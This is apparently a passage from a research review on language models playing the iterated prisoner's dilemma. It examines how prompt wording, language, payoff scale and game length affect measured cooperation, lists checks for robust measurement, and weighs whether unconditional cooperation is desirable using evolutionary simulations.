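Unlike a neutral change, telling a model that it is cooperative or selfish gives it a reason to behave differently, so the check is whether its behaviour moves in the intended direction. Qwen3 235B-A22B moved strongly in the opposite direction, cooperating in 7.2 percent of moves when told it was cooperative and in 79.8 percent when told it was selfish.

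Han and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the police story is ambiguous. If Qwen took "cooperative" to mean helping the police, it followed the instruction by choosing the option that the researchers count as defection.

Alternatively, Qwen may have treated the penalties as rewards. This would swap the selfish and cooperative options, and so would also reverse the effect of the instruction. To help separate the two explanations, one could ask the model which outcome is best for it and run the game without the police story.

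Neither explains the full pattern in the next table, which shows the cooperation rate under the cooperative instruction minus the rate under the selfish one. In the first column, no printed penalty was larger than 1.

| Model | Scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.222 | +0.207 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −0.135 | +0.018 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −0.456 | +0.224 |
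| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −0.911 | −0.679 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.441 | −0.303 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.577 | +0.680 |

Qwen and Grok reversed the instruction at every scale, as we would expect if they consistently misunderstood it. Claude and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reversed it only when the penalties were small, even though the story stayed the same. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never reversed it, so even two models from the same company behaved differently.

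Researchers therefore can't assume that an instruction tested at one payoff size will have the same effect at another. Telling a model to be cooperative might increase ALLC play when the payoffs are of ordinary size, but could increase defection when they are small decimals.

### The same game in five languages

Han et al. and Huynh et al. both ran their games with FAIRGAME, a program that combines a game with prompts in different languages and records the moves. In the later study, language had a large effect on some models. The next table gives cooperation rates at the baseline scale.

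| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

Each figure comes from only 40 games, so gaps of about 0.1 may be due to chance. Many of the gaps are much larger, and the order of the models changes from one language to another. GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in English but far less in Arabic. Claude cooperated more than Grok in Chinese, but in Vietnamese Grok's rate was almost four times Claude's.

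The Arabic and Chinese figures are less reliable because those prompts state penalties but ask for the maximum reward. A model that cooperated more in Chinese than in English may have been responding to this contradiction rather than to the language.

The fault can't explain the differences among English, French and Vietnamese. GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated at a rate of 0.86 in English and about 0.5 in the other two, and Claude's rate was 0.44 in English and 0.26 in Vietnamese. Still, each language had only one version of the prompt, so the cause could be the language or the particular wording. Several independent translations into each language would help separate the two. This design doesn't support conclusions about the culture of the people who speak a language.

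The payoff scale also affected cooperation more in some languages than in others. In English, Grok's cooperation rate rose from 0.14 at the smallest scale to 1.00 at the largest, while in Chinese it rose from 0.39 to 0.66. Four of the five models were most sensitive to the scale in English. The choice of payoffs therefore seems especially important in the many studies that use only English prompts.

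Huynh and colleagues had compared English and Vietnamese prompts at three payoff scales with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. They concluded that the language of the prompt sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model, which agrees with the later figures. Their comparison of payoff scales is less useful, because a scaling test needs the same game at every scale and the smallest set of payoffs, as printed, isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

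### How long the game is expected to last

Changing the expected length of a game can give a player a good reason to change its strategy. A player that wants points should become less cooperative when the chance of another round falls well below GRIM's threshold of 0.5, even if the other players would reciprocate.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Each tournament began with two copies of each model and two of each of ten scripted strategies, making 24 players, and everyone played everyone else. The tournament had five phases. After each of the first four, strategies that had scored well could gain copies and those that had scored badly could lose them. The researchers told the models the chance that the game would end after each round and asked them to maximise their total score.

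| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% cooperation | 87.6% cooperation |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The models cooperated at similar rates in the games most likely to continue, but in the shortest games each seemed to play one of the two unconditional strategies. Gemini almost always defected, and Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini's play as unconditional cooperation.

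Their own figures are evidence against that description of GPT-4o mini. After it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, it cooperated again only 16.7 percent of the time. It retaliated five times, so it must have been in this position six times. An ALLC player would have cooperated in all six. Few retaliations could appear in the cooperation rate because three quarters of the matches ended after a single round, before any response was possible.

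ALLD describes Gemini's moves well in the shortest games, but not in general. When the game had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini played conditionally, cooperating after 99.2 percent of rounds of mutual cooperation but after only 3.4 percent of rounds in which it had been exploited. A player who adjusts to the length of the game would produce a high share of ALLD in the short games.

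Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and the mix of opponents changed from phase to phase, so small differences between these figures are unreliable. Gemini's fall from 77 to 2 percent, however, is too large to dismiss. An announced last round can have a similar but smaller effect. GPT-5, for example, cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth.

### Different stories, and instructions to be rational

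Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, showed early on how much the story around a game can matter. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long outdated, on four single-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They set each game in five stories: a summit between heads of state, a business meeting, an environmental agreement, two colleagues competing for a promotion, and two friends seeking a compromise. Each model played each of the 20 combinations of game and story 300 times.

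GPT-4 always cooperated in the story about friends, in every game it played. In the other stories, it mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma. It would therefore have looked like an unconditional cooperator in a test that used only the friends story, and like a defector in one that used only a business story. In the friends story, GPT-4 explained its choices by citing the value of a lasting relationship, although the rules gave no reason to expect one.

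Lorè and Heydari also estimated how much the game and the story each helped to predict a model's choice. On average, the story mattered about three times as much as the game for GPT-3.5, and the reverse was true for GPT-4. Researchers therefore need to measure the importance of a story for each model, and can't assume that these results hold for current ones.

One of the four games had payoffs that made cooperation the better move whatever the other player did. GPT-4 always cooperated in it, but GPT-3.5 often defected, which neither a self-interested player nor one concerned for the other player would have reason to do. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) used a game of this kind, called a harmony game, to check whether models understood the payoffs. Models without extended reasoning cooperated only about 60 percent of the time. Both an ALLC player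 and a player who only wanted points would have cooperated every time, so on average these models did not behave like either.

Telling every model to be rational doesn't avoid such problems, because the instruction doesn't create a common baseline. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that different model families responded in opposite ways to identical instructions of this kind. Adding the instruction may therefore even reverse a comparison between two families. The word "rational" is also ambiguous, since rational play means defection in a single round but cooperation in a long game against TFT.

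The same study suggests a further check for self-play. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were likely to match theirs as with a copy of themselves. Their cooperation depended on expecting both players to choose alike. A model that knows it is playing a copy may cooperate for this reason, and may not behave the same way with other partners.

A model's behaviour can depend on the prompt and still be predictable. Cuhel and colleagues used only five to ten trial scenarios for calibration and could account for 51 percent of the variation in new scenarios on average, and 70 percent in the best case. A researcher may therefore be able to predict how often a model will cooperate under stated conditions, even if no single share holds across all conditions.

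### Which checks to run, and in what order

A researcher should first decide how large a change would alter the conclusion. With 200 games in each version, a share near 30 percent can shift by about 9 percentage points by chance if the two records in each game always match. A test of that size that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the share is stable. Each check should also compare the fraction of records that always cooperate and the fraction that always defect, since both can change while the average cooperation rate stays the same.

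1. **Repeat the test without changing anything.** When Han and colleagues repeated four conditions with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, cooperation differed by between 0.2 and 3.8 percentage points. If repeated runs differ widely, equally large differences between models or prompts mean little. The model's name should also identify a fixed version, because a provider can otherwise replace the model between runs.

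2. **Make cooperation the better move.** If a model that always defected in the prisoner's dilemma also defects in a harmony game, self-interest doesn't explain its defection. It may have misread the payoffs or may simply prefer one of the options. Until the researcher knows which, its share of ALLD says nothing reliable about how it handles a dilemma.

3. **Swap the names and order of the options.** If the model keeps choosing the same letter or the first option listed, an apparent ALLC player becomes an apparent ALLD player after the swap. The test has then measured a preference for a label or a position.

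4. **Multiply all the payoffs.** A model that passes the first three checks but fails this one may still understand the game, but its shares belong to the payoffs used. A claim about the model should give the range across several scales. If the most common strategy changes, as it did for Grok, the researcher shouldn't describe the model by either one.

5. **Change the story, the language and any instruction about character, one at a time.** If the shares move, the claim holds only for the wording tested. If "cooperative" produces more defection than "selfish", the model may have a different idea of what cooperation means in the story, and the researcher should settle that before interpreting its moves.

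6. **Change the chance of another round.** A change here isn't a fault in the model. If it defects only when the game is likely to be short, the claim that it "always defects" should become a claim about short games. If nothing changes, the model may be following an unconditional strategy or may be ignoring the information, and only an opponent whose moves provoke a response can help to tell which.

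The order matters because a failure early in the list makes the later results hard to interpret. If two identical runs differ by 8 points, an 8-point change between payoff scales can't be attributed to the scale. And if a model hasn't understood the payoffs, the results can't show whether payoff size affects its choices.

Cost is rarely a good reason to skip these checks. Han and colleagues ran 2,000 games with each model, which cost between $3.68 and $67 per model. The whole study cost less than $160, including the pilot and failed runs.

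## Whether more unconditional cooperation is better

A share of ALLC that passes all these checks only describes how a model plays. To call a high share good or bad, a researcher needs a standard, such as the points both players earn together, the points earned by the person the model acts for, the most harm a hostile partner can do to that person, or whether cooperation can last in a population.

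### One example, four standards

Suppose a player's partner is equally likely to follow TFT or ALLD, with the usual payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.9. The last row of the table compares the total of a single ALLD newcomer with the totals of the other players in a population, who all use the same strategy.

| | ALLC | TFT | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average joint total** | 55 | 41.5 | 21.5 |
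| **Player's own average total** | 15 | 19.5 | 12 |
| **Lowest total any partner can force** | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| **ALLD newcomer's total, and the residents'** | 50 against 30 | 14 against 30 | no cooperation to protect |

ALLC is best for the joint total, TFT is best for the player's own average and for keeping defectors out, and ALLD is best for protection against the worst partner. The player's own average depends on which strategies its partners use. If the partner were equally likely to be ALLC, TFT or ALLD, ALLD would earn the most, with 24.7 points, ahead of TFT with 23 and ALLC with 20.

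The joint total favours ALLC partly because it ignores who gets the points. When ALLC meets ALLD, they earn 50 points in total, all of which go to the defector. When TFT meets ALLD, they earn only 23, but the TFT player gets 9. A company that owns both agents should prefer the 50, but someone whose agent is bargaining with a stranger should not.

Equal scores are no better as a standard. Han and colleagues note that studies often treat a small gap between the players' scores as a sign of fairness. In this game, the gap depends only on how much more often one player exploited the other, so two ALLD players finish with equal scores, just as two ALLC players do. In Han and colleagues' data, 31.9 percent of games ended level, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether the players did well or badly.

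The players' combined payoff also leaves out the effects on people outside the game. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion at other people's expense.

### Strategies that models write

It is hard to judge from one model's behaviour whether cooperation lasts in a population. To study this, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, to write complete strategies in words, which GPT-4o then turned into computer programs. A reader can check whether such a program is ALLC by reading the code, without inferring it from a record of play.

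The researchers asked for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies, and collected 25 of each kind from each model under each of three prompts. One prompt described the game directly. Another added a step in which the model criticized and rewrote its strategy. The third told a story, such as a trade negotiation, before introducing the game. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs. In half the conditions, each move had a 10 percent chance of turning into its opposite.

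Neither the aggressive nor the cooperative instruction produced an unconditional strategy on average. Under the direct prompt and without errors, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies still cooperated in 26 to 30 percent of rounds, depending on the opponent, and Claude's in 15 to 21 percent. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies always cooperated with one another, but they cooperated with aggressive strategies in only 37 percent of rounds. The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly started by cooperating and then played something close to tit-for-tat.

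Willis and colleagues then built populations of 12 players, each with a fixed attitude. For every match, a player randomly drew one of the 25 strategies for its attitude. After all the players had played each other, selection favoured high scorers, as in Nowak and colleagues' finite populations. The process repeated until only one attitude was left. If scores made no difference, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its initial share.

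The table shows how many of 100 runs ended with only aggressive players. The populations began with either four players of each attitude or eight aggressive players and two of each of the other attitudes, so by chance alone 33 or 67 percent of runs, respectively, would end this way.

| Model and prompt | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
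| GPT-4o, direct | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, story | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story | 14% | 17% | 41% | 61% |

The remaining runs ended with only cooperative or only neutral players. With an equal start and no errors, for example, GPT-4o's direct prompt led to a cooperative population in 53 percent of runs and a neutral one in 33 percent. Which attitude won matters little, because the two played almost alike.

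The figure of 66 percent shows how much the starting mix matters. With eight aggressive players, the published scores imply that the sum of a player's average payoffs per round against the other eleven is initially about 21.4 points for either attitude, so selection favours neither at first. From an equal start, the sum is about 22.8 for an aggressive player and 27.2 for a cooperative one, because cooperators meet each other more often.

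Errors increased the number of aggressive endings in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors disguise aggression, since a player can't tell a deliberate defection from an accident. The scores also support a simpler explanation, that errors reduce the gain from cooperation, which weakens selection and moves the results towards 33 and 67 percent. Under Claude's direct prompt, errors cut cooperative strategies' earnings from one another from 2.99 to 2.07 a round, while aggressive strategies' earnings fell only from 1.56 to 1.51. None of these runs shows errors giving aggression a clear advantage.

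The design also excludes one threat to cooperation. In theory, defectors can return after ALLC players have gradually replaced TFT players. That drift can't happen in this design because a cooperative player always draws from the same 25 strategies, and an attitude that dies out never comes back. The results therefore show which attitude wins from a given start, but not whether it would stay dominant.

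### Four newer models

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. The next table shows how often their aggressive strategies cooperated under the direct prompt, without errors.

| Model | With aggressive strategies | With cooperative strategies | With neutral strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
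| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.2% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.6% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies come closest to ALLD, since they hardly cooperated with anyone. Gemini 2.5 Flash's are also close, since they cooperated rarely and their rate barely changed with the kind of opponent. Claude's aggressive strategies would look like perfect ALLD if they played only each other, but they cooperated in more than a quarter of rounds with the other strategies, so at least some of them respond to their opponents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperated with cooperative partners more than half the time.

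The next table shows how often selection left only aggressive players, again under the direct prompt.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Selection almost eliminated the strategies closest to ALLD when the populations started equal and made no errors. In GPT-5.4 Mini's population, an aggressive player's average payoffs against the other eleven players add up to about 11.7, and a cooperative player's to 24.9. The aggressive player scores less because the others retaliate, cooperating with it in less than 3 percent of rounds. If four players had played ALLD and the other eight ALLC, the ALLD players would have scored 43 each and the ALLC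 players 21. The experiment therefore supports conditional cooperation rather than ALLC.

Aggression did better under some other prompts. With the story prompt and errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive players took over in 40 percent of runs from an equal start and 77 percent from an aggressive majority. Both rates are clearly above chance, so selection favoured aggression here.

Whether the winning strategies are labelled aggressive or cooperative is a poor guide to how well the population does. Self-criticism raised the scores of aggressive strategies relative to cooperative ones in all four models. Zúñiga Bolívar treats this as a danger, but for Claude the rise largely reflects less aggressive play. The gap between the average cooperation rates of its cooperative and aggressive strategies fell from 56 to 16 percentage points. A population of Claude's revised aggressive strategies would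 earn 2.43 per player per round, not far below the 3 of full cooperation, while GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies under the direct prompt would earn 1.02.

Zúñiga Bolívar also concludes that the provider predicts the outcome best, but the evidence for this is thin. Under the direct prompt, from an equal start and without errors, all three statistically significant differences between pairs of models involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one is with Google's other model. Each provider's own model also turned the written strategies into programs, so differences in coding may have affected the results. The 500 runs reuse a single set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt. More runs make the estimated effect of selection more precise, but they can't show what would happen if the model wrote a new set.

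Larger populations may also behave differently. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis et al., 2026) extended the approach and asked models for collective or selfish strategies. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, that study found that newer models made group outcomes worse. The two studies differ in both population size and the kind of selection they use, so either could explain the disagreement.

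### Why larger payoffs favour ALLD in theory

In the evolutionary model of Han and colleagues, ALLD spreads as payoffs grow. The model applies selection to ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS instead of strategies written by language models. It uses the same penalties and the same ten payoff scales as their experiments with language models.

A player sometimes compares its average payoff per round with another player's and may copy that player's strategy. It does so with probability

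1 / (1 + e^(−βλΔ)),

where Δ is the other player's lead at the baseline payoffs, λ is the payoff scale and β, set at 0.1, is how strongly players respond to a lead. If the other player is 2 points ahead at the baseline, the probability of copying is 55 percent. At a hundredth of the baseline it is 50.05 percent, which is almost a coin toss, and at ten times the baseline it is 88 percent. Increasing the payoffs therefore has the same effect as making players more responsive to success.

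New strategies appear so rarely that the whole population nearly always follows a single one. Han and colleagues calculate how likely one newcomer is to take over from each established strategy, and use these probabilities to find the share of time each strategy prevails in the long run. The table compares ALLD's share with the share of language-model records labelled ALLD, averaged over their five main models.

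| Payoff scale | ALLD in the evolutionary model | ALLD labels for language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.7% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 38.2% | 39.5% |
| 1 | 60.6% | 27.7% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 27.1% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 28.3% |

At the smallest payoff scale, copying is almost random and each strategy prevails about a quarter of the time. As payoffs grow, ALLD approaches fixation, where the whole population follows it. Han and colleagues tried 80 combinations of population size, responsiveness and error rate, and ALLD's share was higher at the largest scale than at the smallest in all of them. The share did not rise steadily in 19 combinations, all without errors. Without errors, TFT loses only the opening round to ALLD, so stronger selection can help TFT before ALLD wins.

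Han and colleagues call the comparison between language models and the evolutionary model a constructed contrast, not a test, and they reject the conclusion that language models resist a pressure that evolution does not. Players in the evolutionary model copy those who do better, and unsuccessful rules disappear, whereas each language model in the experiments stays the same however badly it scores. The evolutionary curve was therefore never a prediction of what the language models would do.

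The evolutionary model also has no prompt, so it leaves out the police story, the instructions to be cooperative or selfish, and the language. Differences between models in how language affects them account for 17 percent of the variation in cooperation. Either a preference for cooperation or the prompt's wording could explain why ALLD labels are relatively rare at larger payoff scales. The fall in the average also comes mainly from GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20. A better test would put strategies written by the models under selection at each payoff scale.

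### Do unconditional cooperators feed defectors?

Player, in *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*, links the moral case for ALLC to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. If everyone followed ALLC, nobody would be exploited or need to retaliate. Axelrod called TFT's insistence on an eye for an eye "rough justice". Player still accepts that some retaliation is necessary where there are defectors.

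The case against ALLC is that it harms other players as well as the one who chooses it. Suppose a tenth of a large population plays ALLD, again with a continuation probability of 0.9. The table shows average totals for two versions of the rest of the population.

| The other nine tenths | ALLC earns | TFT earns | ALLD earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All TFT | – | 27.9 | 13.6 |
| Half ALLC, half TFT | 27.0 | 27.9 | 29.8 |

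Replacing half of the TFT players with ALLC players turns defection from the worst choice into the best. If others copy whoever does well, ALLD spreads whenever ALLC players make up more than 4/9 of a population of cooperators. The TFT players then meet more defectors and earn less, even though they retaliate against defection. A person who deploys an ALLC agent can therefore harm people who never deal with that agent.

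This argument is sound for a population in which players meet at random and successful strategies spread. It also assumes that ALLC players can't avoid defectors and that nobody outside the game intervenes. The experiments with strategies written by models don't test it directly, because the cooperative strategies in them usually retaliated.

#### When players know or choose their partners

An ALLC player loses nothing to a partner who is known to cooperate. Even with strangers, it can limit its losses if it is free to leave. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), players can end a match after any round and move on to the next opponent. A defector gets 5 points from an ALLC player who leaves after the first defection, but could expect 50 from one who stays.

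Leaving a defector protects the player who leaves more reliably than it protects everyone else. A defector who finds a new cooperator every round earns 5 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Leaving deters defection only if new partners are hard to find or know the defector's reputation. Tonini and Galke hid a new opponent's identity in the first round. Players could leave in all three of their tournament designs, so comparing the designs can't show how much the right to leave contributed to cooperation.

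#### When players make mistakes

Errors can set two TFT players retaliating against each other, so forgiveness has a value that the table above leaves out. But a player doesn't have to forgive every defection. Generous TFT, for example, cooperates after some defections and retaliates after the rest. Player describes a version proposed by Axelrod that retaliates nine times out of ten.

An ALLD player would expect 17.6 points against that version, compared with 14 against ordinary TFT and 30 for steady cooperation. Defecting once and then cooperating also scores worse than steady cooperation. The defector gains 2 points immediately but risks losing 3 in the next round. At a continuation probability of 0.9, the expected loss outweighs the gain as long as the generous player forgives no more than about a quarter of the time.

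Player also describes a tournament held at Stanford University in 1991, in which 13 strategies chose a level of cooperation between 0 and 100 percent and random errors changed that level. The winner cooperated as long as its opponent's cooperation stayed above 80 percent and retaliated when it fell below. TFT came eighth. This is evidence for tolerating less than full cooperation, but only up to a limit. A researcher who sees more cooperation after defection should therefore check whether it continues when the partner keeps defecting.

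#### When someone else punishes defection

Courts, contracts and platform rules can punish defection so that players don't have to retaliate themselves. With the usual payoffs, a fine of 3 points for every defection would reduce the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2, and the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to −2. Cooperation would then be the better move in any single round whatever the other player did, and ALLC would be a best reply to ALLC, TFT and ALLD. If the authority caught only half the defections, the average fine would be 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn 3.5 points on average, compared with 3 for cooperating, and ALLC players would again be the most attractive targets. With either fine, a player who cooperated while the other defected would still earn nothing in that round unless the fine went to them.

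Whether more unconditional cooperation is better also depends on who does the punishing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models played games in which they could contribute to a common fund. They chose between groups whose members could punish or reward one another and groups whose members could not. Models that reason at length cooperated less, even though they could join a group with punishments and rewards. When punishing costs the punisher part of their payoff, a player who cooperates but never punishes leaves that cost to others. An independent authority that finances its own enforcement avoids this problem.
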